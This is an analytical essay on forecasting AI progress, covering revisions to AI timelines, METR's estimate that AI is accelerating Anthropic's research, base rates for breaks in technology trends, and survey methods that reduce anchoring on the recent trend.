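|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Daniel Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research staff and is harder to achieve. The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

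The later dates at the end of 2025 were a sensible response to slower progress than Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July, after more data had come in. The later dates also went against any interest they had in defending a well-known scenario.

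The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which suggested that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace, or a factor of about 1.7 on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8).

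In August, even the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Starting from 4%, evidence that is five times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't raises the probability only to 17%. Reaching 50% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely. But the 4% came from a model that Lifland and colleagues now think was wrong. Someone who had allowed for that possibility beforehand and started at 15% would reach 47% with evidence that is five times as likely.

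METR's assessment is also a noisy signal. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

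Lifland and colleagues used the estimate to select the runs of their forecasting model that matched an acceleration of 1.7. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. If the overall acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, the part due to AI is only about 1.3, and different runs would match. They also tried simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods need no further acceleration from automation, which makes the forecast less dependent on the model. But much of the data used in the simpler methods comes from Anthropic or METR, so these methods are not independent checks.

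### Overreaction or sound updating?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have revised their views too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind within weeks. One of his objections is that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of that computing power speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. This effect alone makes little difference, because if overall progress doubled, AI and everything else would still account for a factor of about 1.6 (2 / 1.24).

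Tadepalli's doubts about how much AI helps researchers are more damaging. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, and he calculates from their answers a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That would accelerate overall progress by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12, though he thinks the true figure is higher. Combined with the extra computing power, it would explain an acceleration of about 1.4 times, the same as METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models.

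Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only AI research. Someone who thinks AI will struggle to learn other work, for lack of data, has no reason to change that view based on that study. This limitation weakens the forecast about AI researchers less than the forecast about AI that beats experts at virtually everything.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless thinks a strong update towards shorter timelines is clearly justified. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research more than he expected, and that speed-up is also growing faster. Both would bring full automation of AI research closer.

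In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many others are making changes they should have made months ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

His account fits system neglect quite well. Many small signs of faster progress over several months can be stronger evidence than one dramatic report, just as 32 heads in 60 flips are stronger evidence than four in five. A forecaster might respond too little to the small signs and too much to the dramatic report, and end up near the right answer because the two errors offset each other.

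Under Nordhaus's test, repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters are revising too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in a row in 2026, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. The forecasts also changed direction between 2025 and 2026, which is weak evidence of overreaction. Four revisions are far too few to tell whether the project revises too little or too much, especially because they don't all concern the same milestone.

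Forecasters had good reason to shorten their timelines in November, because the new evidence pointed to a faster pace, to which the August model gave almost no probability. The size of the change is harder to justify while the estimate behind it could reasonably be 1.4 or 2. If forecasters did overreact, their timelines should on average lengthen again during 2027, even without disappointing news about AI progress.

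## Estimating the chance of a break before it happens

AI forecasters have to estimate the chance of a break, whereas participants in the urn experiments knew the chance of a switch before each draw. Forecasters can start from how often other trends have broken, how long the present trend has lasted, or what is driving it. Depending on the starting point, the estimated chance of a break in the next three years ranges from under 1% to more than 70%.

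### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities to learn how likely one is in AI. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019). Many came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora or from people hoping to earn a bounty, and they found some by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

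The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. They counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

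AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Only 14 of the jumps, in 12 trends, were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. One was the first nuclear weapon. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that explosives had improved over about a thousand years from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The 1945 bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

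The researchers chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar trends. The number of jumps they count also depends on which curve they extend from the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a huge 19th-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the earlier ships better.

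On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in 0.1% of years, but many of the records cover centuries with few data points. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. Epoch AI's ECI analysis had 17 record-setting models in four years. If each had a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of a jump would be about 6% a year. That is about 60 times the 0.1% annual rate, although both estimates use jump rates from the same study.

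Neither fits AI well, because ten years of progress is a much larger change in a fast-moving field. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress in time horizons is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. The jump in the ECI when reasoning models appeared was worth about nine months of progress, so the study would not have counted it. The researchers examined two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years or more in either.

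More relevantly, 15 of the 38 trends changed pace fairly sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (loses all electrical resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If the link holds, a jump is a reason to suspect that the pace has changed too, as it did in the ECI. But the 15 trends do not give a yearly rate of breaks, because their records vary so much in length.

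### Counting breaks in the AI record

A forecaster can instead count breaks in AI progress itself. METR's record of time horizons starts in 2019 and has one well-supported change of pace, in 2024. That is one break in about seven years. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt) = 1 − e^(−3/7) ≈ 35%

for λ = 1/7 and three years.

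A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. The 95% interval for λ runs from about one break in 280 years to one in 15 months, which puts the chance of a break anywhere from 1% to 91%. If the apparent acceleration since October 2025 is a second break, the estimated chance rises from 35% to 58%.

The count is also open to the same bias as the study of past technologies. People look for breaks in AI data partly because AI has moved fast, and a series that has changed slowly for seven years gets little attention.

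### The age of the trend

Another approach needs no count of earlier breaks. Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. There is an even chance of arriving in the second half, when less time remains than has already passed, so the median remaining life of the trend equals its age. More generally, if the trend is *a* years old, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

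*t* / (*a* + *t*)

Scott Alexander applies this rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His example is a passer-by who knows only that one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and another erupted ten minutes ago. The formula puts the chance of an eruption in the next hour at about one in a billion for the first geyser and 86% for the second.

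For AI, he dates the trend from 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years, which is 2 / (7 + 2). But Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* puts the last break in April 2024. That makes the current trend only 2.7 years old, and the chance of a change within a year is 1 / 3.7, or 27%. The uncertainty about the date of that break has little effect on the estimate, since dates across its 90% interval give between 21% and 30%. The forecaster's choice of which changes to count as breaks has a much larger effect.

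| Starting point | Chance of a change within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large, robust jumps in past technologies, per year | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The same jumps, per new record | 6% | 16% |
| One break in seven years | 13% | 35% |
| Two breaks in seven years | 25% | 58% |
| Trend unbroken since 2019 | 13% | 30% |
| Trend unbroken since April 2024 | 27% | 53% |
| Trend unbroken since October 2025 | 48% | 73% |

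The top two rows concern jumps far larger than any in the AI record, so they aren't really comparable with the others. The remaining rows still put the chance of a break within one year anywhere from 13% to 48%. A constant rate implies that an old trend is as likely to break next year as a young one, while the age rule implies that trends become less likely to break as they get older. Seven years of data are too few to show which is right for AI.

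The age rule makes two assumptions that often fail. One is that the forecaster asks at a random point in a trend. People tend to ask about the next break just after the last one, when they know they are near the start of a trend. A month after a break, the rule gives a 92% chance of another within a year, which is hard to believe.

The rule also assumes that the forecaster does not understand what produces the trend, and Alexander recommends it only as a default for people in that position. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it should use those facts to forecast an epidemic, however long it has lasted. An engineer could have calculated that the ramjet, a type of jet engine, would reach its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and used that to predict when airspeed records would stop rising.

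Forecasters who know that a trend has a limit still need to know when the trend will reach it. For example, birth rates cannot fall forever, but the United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling rates would soon level off, and they kept falling.

A forecaster who understands the causes of a trend can also see a jump coming. Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. Rockets were improving faster than planes but did not yet have the range. A missile that coasts unpowered across an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour, so the record speed for a crossing was bound to jump as soon as a rocket could make one. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, which equaled several hundred years of progress on the old trend.

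### What could speed AI progress up

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI increasingly does AI research. Better AI then helps build the next AI sooner, and the gains could compound.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on overall progress is smaller than the effect on researchers. She measures capability by effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

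Suppose that training compute and algorithms each contribute half of the progress. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because the total has to rise from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic improvement depends on the square root of labour, so tripling that pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

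Even that is not enough to sustain the faster pace. Good ideas get harder to find, and researchers who work faster use up the easy ones sooner. Companies used to make up for this by hiring and buying more computing power. At double the pace, the help from AI has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now make researchers about ten times as productive if it is responsible for doubling Anthropic's overall pace.

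This model can therefore produce a runaway acceleration or one that fades, depending on whether AI's usefulness to researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

### What could slow it down

Developers have been raising computing power, spending and the supply of training data at rates that may not last. Spending growth could speed up or slow down. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a loop in which revenue pays for more computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. If sales disappoint, the loop could reverse, with lower revenue leading to less spending on computing power. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel thought the boom in data centres was a bubble.

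Electricity could limit growth in computing power even if funding continues. The panel's experts expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow only 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2030. If they are right, a developer that wants to increase its computing power tenfold in that time will have to make up the difference with more efficient chips or a larger share of the total capacity.

The supply of data is harder to judge. Researchers have so far found new ways to generate training data when old sources ran short, but nobody knows how long they can continue.

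A method can also run out of room to expand. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because of the way developers expanded reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer's total computing power grows fourfold in a year while the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%. Reinforcement learning then gets 40 times as much computing power. Once the share stops rising, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year.

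The post put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same doubling time in November, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

Governments or companies could also slow AI deliberately, and a forecaster who studied only chips and algorithms would miss this cause. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Dario Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly.

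### A pilot forecast of threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting to estimate the probability of a sharp acceleration.

The question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so growth that sped up only in mid-2028 would have to reach far more than three times the old pace.

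The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of progress most likely to speed up, and both doubted that progress in physical computing power would speed up.

The forecasters also said how their answers would change if AI passed certain tests. Assuming AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. So most of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about what AI would soon be able to do. A score above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely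 than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The pilot had only 18 participants, so recruiting one or two different people could have moved either median a good deal. Only four of the experts had research experience in machine learning or a doctorate in computer science, and some forecasters seem to have understood the definition differently from others. The pilot is best read as evidence that informed people took a threefold acceleration seriously but thought it unlikely.

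### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

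METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, though it thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion matters more for a forecast than the figure of 1.9, but outsiders cannot check it because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

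Other findings are reasons for more caution. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. METR offers two possible explanations for its lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

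Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts a number on his objection that extra computing power for experiments deserves part of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test those ideas. In the Greenblatt model that he uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

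If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's estimate that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration would give AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The distinction matters for the future because a company can run out of money for experiments while its AI is still improving.

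Given this assessment, the superforecasters' 8% in the pilot forecast also now looks too low. Growth in the ECI had already sped up about 1.9-fold in 2024, after the pilot's reference period ended. Another 1.9-fold acceleration would bring the pace to about 3.6 times the old one, above the pilot's threshold, while a 1.4-fold acceleration would bring it to only 2.7 times. This comparison is rough because it treats ECI points as a measure of effective compute, and the pace would also have to last for two years.

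Detailed knowledge of causes did not guarantee a good forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, although he built the model that others now use to analyse the speed-up. He was nearly right if the true figure is 1.4, but not if it is 2.

Companies' own safety thresholds may give some warning of a further acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already passed that threshold.

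### Why a break can go either way

Counting past breaks and measuring a trend's age don't show whether the next break will be a speed-up or a slowdown. The airspeed record had one of each. According to AI Impacts, it rose by 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year after that. But the last record in AI Impacts' data dates from 1976, and Alexander says it still stands.

A large jump can also come just before a long standstill. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 within about a century of starting to build pyramids, and nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The study of past technologies searched only for jumps above the trend, so it cannot show how often a standstill follows a jump.

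A forecaster who allows for a break should therefore widen the forecast in both directions. Suppose the longest time horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the forecast is for one year ahead. The forecaster puts the chance of an immediate break at 30%, and the break is equally likely to make the pace 50% faster or 50% slower.

| Scenario | Probability | Doublings in a year | Time horizon after a year |
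|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | 15% | 1.7 | 86 hours |
| No break | 70% | 3.3 | 272 hours |
| Faster pace | 15% | 5.0 | 864 hours |

Including a chance of a break leaves the median at 272 hours but lowers the 10th percentile to 86 hours and raises the 90th to 864, even before the forecaster allows for noise in the estimates.

The average number of doublings is still 3.3, so the rise in the average number of hours, from 272 to about 333, is not a reason to expect faster progress. The average rises only because, under exponential growth, a speedup adds more hours than an equal slowdown removes.

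A forecaster needs evidence about causes to conclude that a speed-up is more likely than a slowdown. METR's assessment provides some evidence for the next year or so, since it found that AI was helping researchers and that there was no obvious bottleneck. The case is weaker over five years because limits on money and electricity will have had more time to take effect.

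## Ways of questioning forecasters that reduce anchoring on the recent trend

A forecaster can believe that a break is fairly likely and still give a forecast that leaves it out. When asked only for the longest AI time horizon at the end of next year, many people extend the trend and adjust it only slightly. Psychologists and survey designers have several methods for getting a fuller answer, but nobody appears to have tested any of them in a controlled experiment on a break in an AI trend. The evidence comes from other tasks, such as valuing used cars and predicting epidemics, and from surveys of AI researchers, most of whose forecasts can't be checked for years.

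### Asking about the break separately

One method replaces a single question with three. The forecaster first gives the chance that the pace will change before the target date, then the chance of the outcome if it changes, and then the chance of the outcome if it does not. A formula combines the answers:

P = p·P(break) + (1 − p)·P(no break)

Here *p* is the chance of a break, and P(break) and P(no break) are the chances of the outcome in each case. Suppose the outcome is a time horizon above 40 hours by a set date. A forecaster gives this a 5% chance if the trend holds and a 65% chance if progress speeds up, and puts the chance of a speed-up at 25%:

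0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5% = 20%

About four fifths of that 20% comes from the possible speed-up. Someone who thought only about the trend would have answered 5%.

The formula can also be used to find inconsistent answers. If the same forecaster says 8% when asked directly, their other answers imply a 5% chance of a speed-up, not 25%. In this example, every 10 points on *p* add 6 points to the result, so the result depends heavily on the basis for *p*, such as past break rates or known causes. A slowdown needs its own case. With a 15% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 40 hours, the total falls slightly, to about 19%.

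The Forecasting Research Institute used this design in its survey on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and also asked for an outright forecast of each quantity. The researchers checked that the probabilities added up to 100% and that the scenario forecasts did not conflict with the outright ones. They invited people with conflicting answers to revise them, and the revisions changed the group results little.

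Forecasters were asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Combining their published answers gives a rough test of whether the outright forecasts left something out.

| Group | Outright forecast | Combined from the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| Superforecasters | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Public | 12.0% | 14.4% |

The combined figure is higher than the outright forecast by about a quarter for economists and a fifth for the public, as we would expect if the outright forecasts gave the faster scenarios too little weight. But the calculation mixes average probabilities with median forecasts, and medians don't combine exactly, so the method of calculation could explain some of the gap. We won't know which column is closer until 2030. The survey took participants eight hours on average, which few organisers can ask of a panel.

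*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested a similar approach against known outcomes. Several AI models predicted the results of economics studies, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to consider a mixture of scenarios. The scenario prompt did not consistently improve accuracy. An older experiment on people, reported in *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), found that splitting a question into parts made their estimates neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Neither test involved a change of regime, which is where splitting the question should help most.

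### Naming the cause

A forecaster may find "a speed-up" too vague to judge. The organiser can instead name a possible cause, such as AI agents that can run month-long research projects, and ask how likely it is and what the forecast would be with and without it. The same formula combines the answers.

In a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about the chance of a threefold acceleration when they assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. They still disagreed about its consequences. Experts gave each of four extreme events, such as a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year, a median chance of over 18%, and superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. Asking only for the chance of an extreme event would not have shown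 that most of the disagreement was about the effects of acceleration.

Forecasters can also interpret the same condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match people in all areas, while the superforecasters were split on whether it meant that. Part of the disagreement between the two groups may therefore have been about what the question meant.

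A forecaster who adds up the chances of a long list of overlapping causes will overestimate the chance of a break. Suppose cheaper chips have a 20% chance of speeding up progress and automated research has a 15% chance. These add up to 35%, but the chance that at least one of them speeds up progress is 32% if they are independent, and 20% if automated research would speed up progress only when cheaper chips did too.

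*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions for a different reason. A policymaker who is given only a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether a particular decision would raise or lower it, but might be able to if given separate forecasts with and without that decision.

### How detail inflates a scenario's probability

Describing a possible break in detail can make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this effect in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full list assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the list without three of the main causes, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems",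 but it assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In one of their studies, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes that added up to 73%.

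Detailed scenarios can distort political experts' forecasts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to work through increasingly detailed scenarios for questions such as whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes then added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas than among those with one big theory, even though the experts with many ideas generally forecast better. Detailed scenarios may therefore most distort the forecasts of the experts an organiser would most want on a panel.

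A label alone may have a similar effect. After the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organisers surveyed the participants again. One question asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak. Another asked for the chance of such a year by 2100 without mentioning AI. Anything that satisfies the first question also satisfies the second, so the second answer should be at least as high. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the medians:

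| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Output growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |

Support theory is one possible explanation, since the first question suggests a way for growth to take off. Respondents may also have skimmed the definition and answered about powerful AI in general. The wording affected the experts' forecast more than 30 extra years did.

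Requiring the probabilities to total 100% does not solve the problem, because the answers in the car study did total 100% and leaving out causes still distorted them. It is safer to describe every scenario, including a continued trend, in about the same amount of detail, and to ask for the total chance of a break before anyone lists its possible causes. An organiser who describes four routes to a speed-up in a paragraph each, and continued growth in one line, should expect forecasters to give a speed-up a high probability.

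### A LEAP question that misled its readers

In 2025 the LEAP panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Experts forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this predicted share of votes as the probability of the rapid scenario.

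Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, uses election forecasts to explain the difference between a predicted share and a probability. If a candidate is predicted to get 55% of the vote, their chance of winning isn't necessarily 55% and could easily be 90%.

The two numbers can also differ because the panel may judge wrongly. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal imagines someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to otherwise. By the combining formula, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 36%, more than 1.5 times the chance the person gives to rapid progress itself.

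Nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question. The institute corrected the wording of its report. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking about the panel because the organisers can score the answers in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been. titotal suggests asking for both, with each person's own probability first and then a scorable question about the panel.

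The scenarios may have influenced the answers too. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs. Bouchard argues that this suggested too high a minimum to the panellists. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. The author also said that LEAP was testing how much wording affects its results.

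The answer format matters most for very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Forecasts of a rare break could also depend on the format, so an organiser should try both formats before trusting either.

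### Showing several trends and a current figure

Forecasters who see one trend line are likely to stay close to it. An organiser can show them the latest figure with its date, both the long-run and recent trends, and how often the series has changed pace. The date matters because forecasters may start from an old figure, as many apparently did with AI revenue in the survey for 2025.

The choice of trend lines shown to forecasters can also mislead them. From a time horizon of 27 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 89 hours after a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives 272 hours. A forecaster might take these as the limits of what is plausible. That range includes a large slowdown from the recent trend but no speed-up. An organiser who wants forecasters to consider a break in either direction also needs to show a line above the recent trend.

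The way a question expresses growth also affects people's answers. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked participants how many cases they could prevent by slowing the spread of a hypothetical epidemic. Most drastically underestimated the number, but errors were smaller when the question gave the doubling time instead of the daily percentage growth rate. Growth was steady in each version, so the experiment shows how to help people extend a trend, but not how to help them notice that it has changed.

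There is less evidence that considering past break rates helps. The study in which AI models predicted economics results also tested a prompt to consider a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Like the prompt about scenarios, this prompt did not consistently improve accuracy. The models may already have been using such cases.

### Asking for dates instead of values

An organiser can ask when the time horizon will pass 100 hours instead of asking what the time horizon will be in a year. Under exponential growth, this makes large disagreements easier to see clearly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, two forecasters who differ fourfold on the length of the time horizon differ by only about seven months on when it will pass 100 hours.

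When Schonger and Sele asked participants in the epidemic task how much time a slower spread would gain, instead of how many cases it would prevent, the median participant got the right answer.

Surveys of AI researchers have tested something slightly different. Half of the respondents are given a year and estimate the probability that AI will reach a milestone by then, while the other half are given a probability and estimate the year. The two versions should give matching answers, but they usually don't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports differences on every forecasting question in the first large survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey, people who estimated years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who estimated probabilities.

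The effect appeared again in the largest of these surveys, which covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they average the two. One early outcome favours the shorter timelines. The combined forecast gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in three. But any change that moved forecasts earlier would have improved accuracy on this question and reduced it on direct air capture. Asking for a number of years may make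 people more optimistic about technology without making them better at anticipating breaks.

The effect does not appear in every survey either. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI will have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person perspective. Answers to the two versions of the question did not differ significantly.

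Questions about dates also have to allow for events that never happen. People who supplied years in Dreksler and colleagues' survey could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. In its spring 2026 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by asking first for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then for the year if they do. The experts' medians were 80% and 2050. Combining them gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' other answers imply that the chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so reporting 2050 as their overall median would be about seven years too early.

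The definition of the milestone can matter even more than the form of the question. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined forecast was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. But people asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their forecasts later. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range of years, such as 2048 to 2103 for full automation, because a single median hides so much uncertainty.

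Asking the same panel for both a date and a value is an easy way to check whether its forecasts are consistent. LEAP's experts forecast time horizons for the end of 2026 that fitted the old trend, but their date for eight-hour tasks implied growth several times slower after that. An organiser who noticed the inconsistency during the survey could have asked them which answer they meant.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

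Considering the opposite is a standard remedy for anchoring. A forecaster writes down an estimate, lists reasons why it might be wrong, and then revises it. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested a version of this on 60 German car experts in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). The experts valued a used car after hearing a suggested price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Their average valuations differed by 1,043 marks depending on which price they had heard. When the researchers also asked for arguments against the suggested price, the difference fell to 347 marks.

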